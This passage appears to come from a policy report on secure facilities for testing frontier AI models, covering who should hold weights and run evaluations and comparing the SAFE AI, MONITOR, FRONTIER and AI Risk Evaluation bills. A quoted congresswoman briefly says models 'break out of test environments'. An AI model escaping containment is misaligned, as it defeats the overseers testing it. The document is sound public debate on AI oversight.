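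A company with good intentions still faces this conflict. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the leading House bill and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading of a leaked draft, but it shows why a company's promise to judge its own models strictly will not satisfy everybody.

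A government agency has no product to sell. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which hosts the SL5 Task Force, thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, having the government test their models could be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors. It also warns that a rule requiring CAISI to assess every model would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

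Government ownership brings its own conflicts. An agency that breaks into foreign computers might want to use a model that is good at hacking, and might hide the flaws it finds instead of having them fixed. Outsiders would find it hard to challenge secret test results. A single agency with copies of every leading model and a say over which ones the public may use would also have a great deal of power. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House has already put Jay Clayton, the head of the intelligence services, in charge of its new Super Intelligence Force.

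Developers may hesitate to hand over their weights for the same reasons, especially after the government caused two models to go offline in June. Their weights would not necessarily be safer on government systems, either. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently break into even high-security ones. The Federation suggests some checks on the enlarged CAISI it proposes, including annual reports to Congress and a Government Accountability Office review after three years. Limits on what the government may do with a model after the test would probably reassure developers more.

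The national laboratories offer a compromise. They have guarded nuclear secrets for decades, and they could start without waiting for a new building. They are not always neutral, because some use commercial AI models for their own research and would not want to lose access to them. Still, a laboratory with a contract to run tests, and no power to decide on releases, would have less reason to bias its results than the developer or an agency that wanted the model for itself.

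The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that giving CAISI more money to run tests would not be enough, because adequate tests do not exist yet. It proposes licensing private, independent verification organisations, which would attract investment and talent to the science of testing. At present METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems, depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

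This is a good argument for having several groups design tests, but a weaker one for letting them all hold weights, because each would need its own secure site and every extra site is another target. The market is also very small. If there are five customers of equal size, a verifier that upsets one of them could lose a fifth of its possible income. Lawmakers could reduce the pressure to please customers by having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a common fee.

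Joint ownership by several states would spread the power more widely and make it harder for one government to hide an alarming result. It would also be the slowest option to set up, because the partners would have to accept each other's security clearances and the United States would have to agree to give foreign officials access to its companies' most valuable models. For now, secure enclaves could give allies some of the benefit without a shared building.

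For the United States, the most practical arrangement is probably a small site owned by the government and run by a national laboratory. CAISI and licensed outside groups would bring their tests to the site, and the developer would keep a representative there to watch how its weights were handled. A separate official would decide whether the model could be released, and at least one body outside the executive branch would see the full results. This would still depend on the government's good faith, but no single organisation would own the model, test it and profit from the result.

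### What the bills in Congress would provide

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. An older Senate proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the work to the Energy Department.

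| Bill | Who would test | Power over models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft; one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | New Senate bill; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Original House bill from July; revision has no formal Republican backer |
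| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Tests first, then a recommendation to Congress | Not law |

The SAFE AI Act would change evaluators' work most. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and could catch a dangerous model while it was still on research computers. The Act would also impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger rules, according to a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said companies currently write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

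The other two bills would keep the government from doing most of the testing itself. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that relied on independent audits and uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

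The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to providing for secure testing. It calls for a "secure testing and evaluation program" and would require the Energy Department to begin evaluations, some of them classified, within 90 days of the bill becoming law, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could meet that deadline only with rooms and computers it already has. It would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The options include nationalisation, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomes this as a sign of seriousness, but it would alarm people worried about concentrated power.

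Congress is very interested in AI but has passed little law on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The present Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

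The White House is moving faster. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That may mean more trained people examine the models within weeks, but the auditors will work for the companies they audit, and probably on those companies' computers.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also gain the authority to order a company to stop using a model before it has a secure site for finding out how dangerous the model is. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. On Hashim and colleagues' timetable, if the bill became law in January 2027, most of it would take effect around July 2028, and the government could lack a secure site until then.
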